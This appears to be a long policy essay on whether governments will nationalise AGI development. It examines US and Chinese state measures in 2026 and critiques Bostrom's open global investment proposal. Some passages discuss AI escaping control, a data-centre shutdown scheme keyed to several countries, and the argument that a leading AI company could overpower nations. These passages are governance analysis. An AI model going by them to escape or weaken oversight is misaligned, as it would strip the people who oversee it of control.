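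Clayton's statements suggest that he mainly fears a rival state. He calls the technology a national security issue and told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". In September, Dario Amodei had proposed a coordinated slowdown to give developers more time to evaluate new models. Clayton rejected the idea, saying that no American should think it a good strategy. In 1954, officials who feared losing a nuclear race opened atomic energy to private companies because they thought this would speed up development. Clayton apparently has a similar reason to leave AI companies in charge of their own research.

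The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. It also asked the president's council of science advisers to report on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The last topic could cover fears of an AI that nobody controls. The force's own report is due within 120 days of the charter's adoption, by 12 February 2027.

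House Democrat Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and her fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would provide real protection or just publicity. Their criticism has some merit because the government says the report will recommend better ways to use powers that agencies already have. A new duty to report breaches would probably require a law, and Democrats won control of Congress in November, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

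The Justice Department task force announced on 5 November will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI and work with Clayton's group. It has a wide remit, but its main aim is to stop foreign states, criminals and fraudsters from misusing American AI. The department was offering to protect the companies' technology rather than take it from them. The task force is also instructed to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators".

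### Control by degrees or private development by choice

Kalash argues that AI nationalisation has already begun. He thinks democracies are unlikely to seize the leading companies, but says nationalisation usually starts with measures such as shareholdings, subsidies, export controls, national-security vetoes and dependence on government contracts. He sees the same trend abroad. India, for example, has reportedly considered a small stake in Sarvam AI, a publicly supported developer, and the Gulf states invest in AI through their sovereign wealth funds.

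Kalash's definition is too broad to show where this trend leads. Governments subsidise farmers, buy most of what some weapons makers produce and restrict exports of machine tools, often for decades without taking over the industry. The reason for a shareholding also matters, because a government that helps pay for a company's computers may want a return on its money, whereas one that takes a golden share wants to influence decisions. Kalash recommends stakes that would give the state no control, and taking them would not be a move towards nationalisation as this reference uses the word.

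The order of events in the United States does not suggest steadily increasing control either. The most forceful measures came first, with the Pentagon's threats in February and the Commerce Department's order in June. The September accord relied on voluntary promises, and the October task force was told to avoid overregulation. Officials could have moved closer to control by asking for a veto over new models in return for lifting the June order or signing the accord, but they settled for cooperation.

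Kalash is right that the government's influence can grow without a formal takeover. The June order already gave companies a reason to cooperate, and the accord could give them auditors and board committees that a later law could turn into compulsory inspectors. A government that could inspect and license frontier models might decide it didn't need to own the companies, just as Congress decided in 1964 that the government didn't need to own nuclear fuel.

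For now, the administration has chosen to leave development in private hands. It did so after shutting down a commercial model and seeing how quickly a company would obey, so it probably knows how much power it has. Officials seem to believe that private companies are the best way to stay ahead of foreign rivals. This belief could change if an American company began to look more dangerous than a foreign one, and the June order showed that the government could act without owning any shares.

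## China's control over its private AI companies

China's leaders face fewer obstacles to taking over an AI company than an American president, who would need a law, the courts' agreement and money to pay the shareholders. The Chinese constitution promises compensation for private property that the state takes, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company has little chance of stopping a seizure that the leadership wants.

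The Chinese government has taken over or restricted large private companies before. In 2018 it took over the insurer Anbang, and later moved much of its business to a new state-owned company. In November 2020 it stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, ten days after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech. In July 2021 it ordered companies that tutored schoolchildren in core subjects to become non-profits, which wiped out most of the industry.

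Legal limits would not stop a state with this record from acting if it thought AGI threatened its power. Yet by early December 2026 China had no state monopoly on advanced AI and had apparently not tried to create one. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and others were competing to build the best models, mostly under private control. The state had focused on controlling what content their products could give the public, who could buy the companies and where some of their staff could travel.

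### Registration and content review

The Chinese government first regulated what AI services could say. Rules that took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT, require companies to register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and to pass a security assessment, before offering it to the Chinese public. The content must uphold the Party's ideology, including its "Core Socialist Values", according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence industry in China*. Under a technical standard from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

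Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to selected users in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after the authorities approved it.

The 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company does not offer to the public. A company could therefore train a far more capable system and use it for its own research without registering it. The rules protect the Party from what a chatbot might tell millions of people, but do little to protect it from a company that secretly builds AGI.

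### Shareholdings, party committees and state funds

Chinese officials sometimes take a golden share in a private company, as the US government did in US Steel. In 2021 a state-owned investor bought 1 per cent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. It held licences for some of ByteDance's Chinese apps, so the state was probably more interested in news and video than in AI research.

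The closest equivalent at a leading AI developer is the state's stake in DeepSeek, which first accepted outside money in 2026. It raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, at a valuation above $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Most investors had to join a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, which gave them no votes and locked up their money for five years. Only the state-backed AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan himself, so the outside investors together probably bought less than a tenth of the company, and the fund's stake is far too small to outvote him.

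The Party also has organisations inside private companies. Its constitution calls for one in any workplace with at least three Party members, and company law requires employers to support their activities. In April 2018, after regulators closed a popular ByteDance joke app, the company's founder publicly apologised and promised to strengthen the Party's work there and hire thousands more content reviewers. Outsiders can rarely tell whether these organisations influence decisions about research.

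State funds give the government another way to influence AI companies. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's second round in October 2026. Jiang's (2026) *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* reports that Liang had repeatedly told investors in May that he was committed to pursuing AGI, so the institutions knew they were funding an attempt to build it. China bought a minority stake and left the founder in charge, whereas Bostrom would expect a state to take over such a project.

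### Chips and travel permits

The Chinese state could do more to create a monopoly by controlling computing power than by any other means, because Chinese companies are short of it. The Financial Times reported that the internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance in September 2025 to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. This helped Chinese chipmakers without favouring any one AI developer. Some local governments also give companies vouchers towards the cost of computing, which helps smaller developers survive. If the state wanted a single national project, it could send the scarce chips there and let the other companies fall behind, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

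China has tightened its controls on people faster. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, but *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the report as carried by The Straits Times, calls their extension to private firms unusual. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank.

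By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the limits cover. Separate public rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

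Researchers might leave in response to any government takeover. Travel limits make that harder, but they could also lead to more departures, because ambitious engineers may emigrate before they become important enough to be restricted.

### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as screening job applicants or analysing shares. Its parent company started in Beijing in 2022, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and laid off most of its Beijing staff. On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

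In January, China's planning agency, commerce ministry and competition regulator began reviewing Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus. In March the authorities stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. By then the sale had closed and Meta had started to build the technology into its own products. On 27 April the planning agency prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to cancel the deal.

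The agency did this in one sentence that gave no reasons and did not name Meta, as Artvoice's *Manus Was Meta's $2 Billion AI Deal And China Just Killed It* (2026) points out. Press accounts that attribute the decision to fear of losing technology are therefore partly inference, though plausible. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports that the development teams had worked in Beijing and Wuhan. It also cites a report that American investors would now need government approval to put money into Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance. A source briefed on the agency's thinking told the Financial Times that the order was meant to deter similar sales and gain leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

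Meta complied, and by 12 June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August Manus announced that it would operate independently again, according to *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-owned China Daily.

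China reversed the completed sale of a foreign-registered company to one of the world's richest firms. It then let the company resume business, though it could have forced a sale to a state-owned buyer. The case is strong evidence that Beijing will use its power to keep AI technology from a rival state, but weak evidence that it wants to own the technology.

### What Chinese leaders appear to believe about AGI

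It is hard to tell from China's official documents whether the country is racing to build AGI, as American advocates of a government project often assume. One reason is that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". A chatbot that translates, writes code and summarises reports is general-purpose, even if it is much less capable than a skilled person.

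China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for exploring ways to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first major national policy document to mention AGI. But according to the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in the 140-page document. One participant argues that plans have used the phrase since 2017 and that "general-purpose" is the better translation.

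A team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and thinks people make too much of nuances in the Chinese term for AGI. The researcher Pei Wang proposed the term for the same concept that English speakers call AGI, and some industry leaders clearly use it that way. According to a newsletter reproduced by Personal Learnings, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defined it in a speech as human-level general cognitive ability and predicted that AI would go on to surpass people and improve itself. But Wu is a businessman, and officials may mean something more modest by the same term.

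In his statements, Xi has put more weight on using AI than on reaching a particular level of intelligence. At an April 2025 study session for the Politburo, the Party's top leaders, he called for AI that was "strongly oriented toward applications", along with new laws and better monitoring of risks, according to the official account translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Paul Triolo of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session that Xi uses such meetings to signal his views on an industry. China's cabinet similarly said on 16 October 2026 that practical applications should drive innovation and that the country must guard against AI's dangers, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*.

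Scholars draw opposite conclusions from this record. An essay from AEI, an American think tank, argues that Beijing cares much more about spreading AI through the economy than about a breakthrough to AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the state now considers general intelligence attainable and wants both. Each relies on weak evidence. AEI draws on the published account of a meeting, which may leave out some of what leaders discussed. Jamestown cites DeepSeek's success and Wu's prediction, neither of which is a government decision.

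The Chinese state's spending is better evidence of its interest in AGI than the words it uses. Hannas, Chang and Chou, also at CSET, find that China's leading state-funded AI institutes are exploring routes to AGI other than large language models, including systems that learn by acting in real environments. The state therefore takes AGI seriously enough to fund research on it, and state institutes work on it alongside private companies. This does not show that leaders expect AGI within a few years, or that they think a company could use it against them.

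### Why published weights are hard to reconcile with a monopoly

Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models, and the state has encouraged them. A government that wanted a monopoly would probably stop them. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that topped a well-known coding leaderboard within a day. The next day Xi told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", although he also warned about AI's advance, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

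Releasing AI models openly has helped China. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes how open models spread Chinese technology despite American restrictions. Rakuten's largest model, which the Japanese government helped to fund, is built on a DeepSeek model, and Singapore's flagship model is built on one from Alibaba. Chinese companies also learn from each other's releases, which matters because none of them has enough chips.

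By July, however, officials were considering limits. The commerce ministry met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report examined in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. The proposal would ban exports of six, including tools that generate malicious code, and require licences for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

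According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters would need a licence for the weights and other core technology of a large model that passed any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten on a recognised measure. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as much computing, but four had passed two trillion weights.

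The size threshold covers models that the computing threshold would miss. Many Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model's weights is used for each piece of text. Training takes roughly six calculations for each active weight and each piece of text. A model that has 2.5 trillion weights, uses 60 billion of them at a time and trains on 40 trillion pieces of text would need 6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion calculations, or about 1.4 × 10²⁵. That is about a seventh of the computing threshold, but the model would still need a licence because of its size.

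But the ministry also wants to make publication easy. In answers to reporters, reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it promises nearly automatic licences for open-source releases and exempts technology that is already public. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models over the internet, because the ministry does not count that as exporting the technology. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department had counted such use of Anthropic's Fable 5 as an export.

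The controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). A temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately, although its scope was unsettled in November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The duty covers sales of companies to foreign owners, so a deal like the one for Manus would now have to be registered in advance. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that the state broadcaster said on one of its social media accounts that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases. The broadcaster had an interest in reassuring companies, but its report is consistent with what the ministry had promised.

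Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting the supply of open models continue while showing that it can cut it off. This is right for future models, since an automatic licence can quickly become a slow one, but China cannot recall the weights already in use abroad. The licensing proposal also would not limit who may train a model inside China, so even a strict version would be a trade control and not a state monopoly.

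### Three explanations for leaving companies in charge

China's restraint could have at least three causes. Its leaders may not believe that AGI is near. They may believe it is near but see no hurry to act, because they could take over any company at will. Or they may think that competing companies will progress faster than a state project would. All three explanations fit what China has done so far, but they predict different reactions to two possible events.

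| Explanation | If trusted Chinese scientists reported that AGI was near | If a Chinese company took a clear world lead |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders do not believe in AGI | A sharp change of policy | Pride and more exports, with little change in control |
| They can take over at will | Seizure of the leading project, or preparations for it | Inspectors and more state votes inside that company |
| Competition serves them better | More money and chips for several companies | Tighter limits on publishing weights, with the company still private |

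Disbelief is the explanation closest to Bostrom's. It fits the five-year plan's emphasis on applications and brief mention of AGI. It fits less well with the state's funding of AGI research and the commerce ministry's promise in October to keep AI under human control. Even so, officials might regard AGI as a distant goal and loss of control as a problem for later. Budgets and internal assessments would help settle this, but China publishes little of either.

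The idea that China can take over whenever it likes is harder to test, because any amount of inaction is consistent with it. But it does imply that officials should be preparing. They would need to know what companies have built but not released, hold copies of the weights and have people able to run them. Travel limits and the vote in DeepSeek are small steps toward this, but the content rules don't help because they leave private research alone. Officials who are relying on a late takeover may be overconfident, since a fast takeoff could leave them as little time as it would leave the Americans.

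Competition best explains how Beijing treats its private AI companies. It has blocked foreign buyers, kept important staff at home and invested in a private laboratory. These measures help Chinese companies catch up without the state taking their place. Publishing weights also helps a country that is behind more than one that is ahead. American officials made a similar judgement about nuclear power in 1954. The October proposal, which came three months after Kimi K3's success and covers models in the world's top ten, may be an early sign that China will share less as it catches up. However, the ministry gives security as its reason, and the promise of automatic licences weakens this evidence.

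These explanations can all be partly true. Leaders who doubt that AGI is near can let companies compete, and being wrong about the date is less risky for them if they trust their power over those companies. China's record is therefore evidence against the idea that a state that closely guards its power will monopolise advanced AI as soon as it becomes important. It is much weaker evidence of what the same state would do if it believed that one of its companies was months away from superintelligence.

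## Bostrom's 2025 proposal to keep AGI in investor-owned companies

The American and Chinese governments have both left AI development mostly to companies, but neither has promised to continue. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) looks for ways to make such a promise believable. In 2014 he predicted that states would try to nationalise a project close to a takeoff. He now argues that there are better options than nationalisation, and suggests how to make it harder and less tempting.

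Bostrom calls his proposal open global investment. Companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide. The state where a company is based would regulate it and could stop dangerous work, but would give up some of its power to take the company over. Bostrom describes this as basically an extension of the status quo. He says he published the proposal for comparison with other plans and is not firmly committed to it. He intends it for the years before full superintelligence, after which he thinks governance may need to change fundamentally.

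### How the AGI company would work

Bostrom's most detailed example is a single American company, which he calls AGI Corp. Anyone in the world, including the governments and citizens of rival powers, could buy its ordinary shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. Other shares could carry 10 or 1,000 votes each, and the company might sell these only to citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI, or give them to its founders. Ideally, charities that work for all of humanity would own a large part of the company.

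The US government could still stop AGI Corp from releasing a product, halt work on more advanced models until they met safety standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. A dangerous project would therefore face what Bostrom calls a dual veto, since it would need the approval of both the company and the government, whereas a state project would need only the government's.

The government could also help AGI Corp by subsidising it, making it harder for competitors to buy chips, or letting it take over competitors. It could ban AGI development without a licence and grant only one licence. That would be a state monopoly with private shareholders, so a plan for avoiding nationalisation could still leave only one company allowed to build AGI. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better. Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, a summary of the debate, finds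 that the version with several companies differs little from the status quo.

One difference between Bostrom's model and the industry in 2025 was that ordinary investors could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic directly. Bostrom suggests that such companies stayed private partly because a listed company has to disclose information that may help its competitors, and because stock-market analysts may not understand why a company gives up profits for ethical reasons. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought the industry closer to his model.

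### Why shareholders might prevent a takeover

The proposal follows from the same reasoning as the 2014 prediction. An AGI company that made enormous profits or became central to national security would be what Bostrom calls "a tempting political target". American defence contractors face a milder version of this danger and protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in the districts of important politicians. An AGI company would employ few people relative to its value, and voters might blame it for destroying jobs elsewhere, so it would need other political supporters.

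Bostrom wants an AGI company to have shareholders who would defend it against a government takeover. If politicians, wealthy families and pension funds owned part of the company, many influential people would lose money when the state seized it. Similarly, multinational companies already bring in prominent local families as co-investors when they build expensive infrastructure in countries with unreliable courts.

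Investor ownership would protect a company best against a government that wanted to take it cheaply. American law requires compensation, and shareholders who expected a good price might not resist. They would resist if they thought their shares would soon be worth far more than the government was offering, which is quite likely for a company close to AGI. But the government would then also have more to gain from taking the company.

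### From pledges to foreign vetoes

The weakest of the protections is a pledge. American leaders would declare their support for the company when it was founded and repeat it from time to time, promising not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Leaders could easily break this pledge, and even if Congress put it into an ordinary law, a later Congress could repeal that law.

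Voters might also want it repealed. Bernie Sanders's plan for public ownership is a one-time 50 per cent tax that large AI companies would pay in shares, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). A public fund would hold the shares and have voting rights and board seats. A promise not to impose punitive taxes would probably rule out such a tax, so today's government would be trying to settle a question that a future majority might reasonably want to reopen.

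Bostrom doubts that a treaty, though more formal, would be safer than ordinary property law. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate on atomic energy, including after the war. Congress ended that cooperation with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense. The Senate had not ratified those agreements as treaties, but ratified treaties have failed too. In an 1868 treaty, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but it seized them in 1876–77 after gold was found there. Under American law, Congress can override a treaty by later passing a conflicting statute.

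Congress cannot override the Fifth Amendment, and foreign shareholders can sue under it in American courts. Bostrom concludes that property rights may be a firmer basis for international cooperation than a treaty. He acknowledges exceptions, such as when a government freezes foreign assets in a national security crisis.

However, the amendment protects the value of property better than control over it. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million for the Black Hills. They have refused the money, now worth about $2 billion with interest, because they want the land. A foreign government that bought shares to influence how AGI developed would likewise get its money back after a lawful seizure but lose that influence.

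Moving assets abroad would make a seizure less rewarding. A foreign holding company could own some of the patents and software, and the AI company could spread its data centres over several countries. If the US government broke its promises, those countries could seize the computers on their territory. In an interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), Bostrom similarly advises countries without leading laboratories to attract data centres because this might get them "a seat at the table". But keeping copies of the model in more countries gives spies more places to steal it from, so Bostrom recommends dispersal only as far as security allows.

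The most radical protection would let foreign governments switch off data centres inside the United States. Each participating country would use a secret cryptographic key to sign a message at regular intervals, and the data centres would run only while enough countries kept signing. If the US government seized the company, the other countries could shut down the data centres by no longer signing.

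Suppose nine countries take part and the data centres need four approvals to run. If five countries object, the other four can keep the computers on. If six object, only three approvals arrive and the computers stop. Halting the project therefore takes two-thirds of the countries, the proportion Bostrom uses as an example. The designers could choose a different threshold, but that would change the risk of accidents. The table assumes that each country has a 5 per cent chance of missing a message by mistake in any one period, and that these failures are unrelated.

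| Approvals needed, out of nine | Countries that must refuse to stop the computers | Chance of an accidental shutdown in one period |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 37 per cent |
| 7 | 3 | 0.8 per cent |
| 4 | 6 | About one in a million |

A high threshold would let one country blackmail everybody else, but a low one would weaken the protection. If four approvals were needed, the United States could seize the company and keep its computers running by persuading or bribing just four governments.

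The device also works only if the host state cannot alter its hardware. American officials would physically control the data centres after a seizure, so they might be able to replace the parts that check for approvals. They would also have to allow the device to be installed. A government that already considered AGI vital to its security would be unlikely to let China hold one of the keys, and might not trust its allies with them either.

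### Who would own AGI

Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer to the rest of the world than an American state project. A project that belonged only to Americans would exclude about 95.8 per cent of the world's population and countries that produce 74 per cent of the world's output.

He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. It is calculated by ranking the world's people from those who own least to those who own most, and plotting the share of the total owned by everyone up to each point in the ranking. If everybody owned the same amount, the line would rise steadily from 0 to 1. The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2*B*, where *B* is the area under the actual line.

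For an American state project in which every citizen has an equal stake, the line stays at zero for the first 95.8 per cent of people and then climbs straight to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1:

*B* = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021

*G* = 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958

This rounds to Bostrom's figure of 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is between 0.90 and 0.92, a little above the 0.89 for all wealth. This is an informed guess, based on shares being more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of listed shares but about 35 per cent of all wealth.

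The result depends heavily on which country runs the project. If citizens have equal stakes and foreigners have none, the coefficient is the proportion of the world's people who live outside the country. China has about 17 per cent of the world's population, so a Chinese state project would have a coefficient of 0.83, which would make it fairer than open global investment. Few people would accept that conclusion, because they would doubt that Chinese citizens had equal influence over the project. Bostrom concedes that the assumption of equal influence is optimistic for Americans too. If a small group controlled the American project, its coefficient would be higher than 0.96 and his argument would be stronger.

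His own model also assumes, generously, that people around the world would own AI companies in the same pattern as other shares. But founders, employees and early investors usually keep a large part of a young company. If this group is tiny compared with the world's population and keeps a fraction *f* of the shares, while the rest are spread with a coefficient of 0.91, the overall coefficient is 0.91 + 0.09*f*. If insiders keep just over half of the shares, it reaches 0.96 and the advantage over an American state project disappears.

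Votes could be even more unequal. If AGI Corp had 998 million ordinary shares and two million founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, the founders would have two-thirds of the votes with 0.2 per cent of the shares. The same formula gives a coefficient of 0.97 for votes, which is worse than for the state project. Bostrom says that these numbers of votes are only an illustration and that ideally both votes and profits would be widely spread. But he also suggests special shares to persuade founders to list their companies, and these shares make the plan less fair to everybody else.

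Fund managers would concentrate votes further. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives, who also make decisions for many people. The comparison is weak because savers usually choose a fund for its fees and returns, and few know how it votes.

Taxes help his case, though less than he suggests. He expects governments around the world to tax the profits and spend the money on people who own no shares. But he acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that, by default, most of the tax on the company would go to its host country. If the United States took 21 per cent of the profits and divided the money equally among Americans, the coefficient for the total gains could be as high as 0.92, no better than with share ownership alone. The gains would reach many more people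 only if other governments taxed their own shareholders too.

The calculation still supports the limited claim that people outside the United States would have some lawful way to share in the profits, whereas under a purely national project they would get only what Americans chose to give them. A poor person in Nigeria would own almost nothing in either case, unless a charity or the Nigerian government bought shares for her.

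### Profits without access

Owning part of an AI company would not entitle anyone to use its products. Bostrom expects that the host state might restrict sales of the best systems to foreigners, and perhaps to its own citizens. The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 did not affect anyone's shares, so none of his protections against expropriation would have prevented it. *Vlade naj UI urejajo, ne pa si jo lastijo*, an essay in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, also argues that such restrictions push other countries to build their own AI. A foreign government might therefore buy shares in American AI companies and still want its own laboratory.

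Bostrom concedes that shares are "certainly not enough" to make rivals stop their own projects. He claims that shares might make rivals race a little less hard, while an American state project would give them more reason to race. In the Gulan interview, he suggests that Chinese investors could buy into American AI companies and Americans into Chinese ones, so that each side would gain something from the other's success.

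Suppose, for example, that two countries each have a company trying to build AGI, and that the first company to succeed will be worth $10 trillion and the other nothing. Without foreign shareholders, winning is worth $10 trillion more to a country than losing. If each country owns 20 per cent of the other's company, the winner gets $8 trillion and the loser $2 trillion, so the difference falls to $6 trillion. Now suppose a company could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent by skipping some safety tests. That would be worth $1 trillion to its country without the shared ownership and $600 billion with it. If the extra risk of an accident cost the country $800 billion on average, skipping the tests would benefit the country only without the shared ownership.

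The example leaves out military power, which a country cannot share by selling stock. Leaders who thought AGI would decide the next war might consider $2 trillion too little to make up for losing that war. The Chinese and US governments have also been moving away from such investment. China undid Meta's purchase of Manus, and the United States can block foreign investments it considers a threat to its security.

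One reader on LessWrong, an online forum that republished the paper in August 2025, doubted that the model could work in China, where property rights are weaker. Bostrom replied that this made a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. That is correct, but he defends the model mainly as realistic, so a low probability is a serious objection.

An international project could offer governments more than profits. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a plan by the philosopher William MacAskill, based on Intelsat, an organisation that governments created to build a worldwide satellite network. Countries would vote according to how much they had invested. Bostrom thinks an Intelsat for AGI might seem more legitimate than a foreign company and might spare its members American taxes. But he thinks governments would need longer to negotiate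 it and might struggle to fund it. They would also have less protection against an American seizure, in his view, because no private investors would have money at stake.

### Rewarding the people who took the risk

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, objected that the plan would make AI companies' founders and early investors extremely rich even though, in his view, they had made human extinction more likely. He said he had not wanted to encourage another AI laboratory, so he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion by June 2026.

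Bostrom answered that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He thought moral praise or blame might be a better response. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10 per cent on incomes above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100 per cent. He has since told the Swiss news site Watson, in *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, that the economic gains from AI should benefit as many people as possible. His position leaves a wide range between a modest tax and confiscation, and investors would want to know at what tax rate the promised protection would begin.

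Another reader worried that a temporary arrangement could become permanent. If an AGI company became the most powerful organisation in the world, it could prevent the reforms that Bostrom expects to follow. The dual veto would help only while the government was still strong enough to use its veto.

### Stopping instead of sharing

Some readers thought the proposal did nothing about the danger of an AI escaping control. Bostrom replied that this problem affects every plan for developing AGI, and that his model at least gives both the company and the government a chance to refuse. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI work, disagreed, arguing that an international agreement to stop before superintelligence would address the danger directly because nobody would build the system.

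Bostrom said he thought people were more likely to make AI safe than to shut it down. Another of his working papers, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Considering only people alive today, he finds that it would often be best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a pause could increase militarisation and competition between states, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026).

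A single AGI company, like a single state project, could pause more easily than several competitors could. Bostrom is neutral between having one company and having several, so his proposal leaves open how easily development could be paused. Having several companies is closer to today's industry and would be easier to adopt, but the companies would find it harder to stop.

### Whether a frightened state would respect property

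On LessWrong, another critic argued that under Trump the US government could not credibly guarantee anything to foreign governments. Bostrom called this an overstatement. He said that foreigners were still buying American assets and that the interest rate on 30-year government bonds was not very high by historical standards, so investors apparently trusted the United States to respect its financial commitments.

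Bond prices are weak evidence that a government would keep a promise not to seize an AGI company, though. A government repays its debts partly because it will need to borrow again. If it believed that seizing the company would give it a decisive strategic advantage, it might not care whether anyone ever lent to it again.

The government might also fear the company itself. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that every country's armed forces may eventually rely on AI to defend them against other AI, and that a company that pulled far ahead could gain unprecedented power. The leading companies were still within a few months of one another when she wrote. If one did pull ahead, officials would want to be sure they could still control it.

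Bostrom's protections could make such officials more anxious. Wide share ownership helps deter a takeover motivated by greed, because it gives influential people a reason to leave the company alone. But a company with computers abroad, foreign governments among its owners and a switch that Washington cannot override would look more dangerous to a government that feared losing control of it. Officials might seize the company before it finished putting these protections in place.

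## Whether official indifference was genuine, and how long private development might last

Bostrom designed his 2025 proposal for a world in which governments might still seize an AGI company. Whether they would depends partly on why they left the companies alone for so long. Official indifference here means the absence of visible government effort to monitor, control or build AGI. It has at least three possible explanations, and private development would last longer under some than under others.

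### Disbelief, concealment and reliance on companies

Officials may have seemed indifferent because they doubted that AGI was near, as Bostrom supposed in 2014. They may have hidden their interest, as GCHQ hid its work on public-key cryptography. Or they may have seen no need for a government project because companies already sold them what they wanted. Each explanation predicts different government spending, hiring and purchases.

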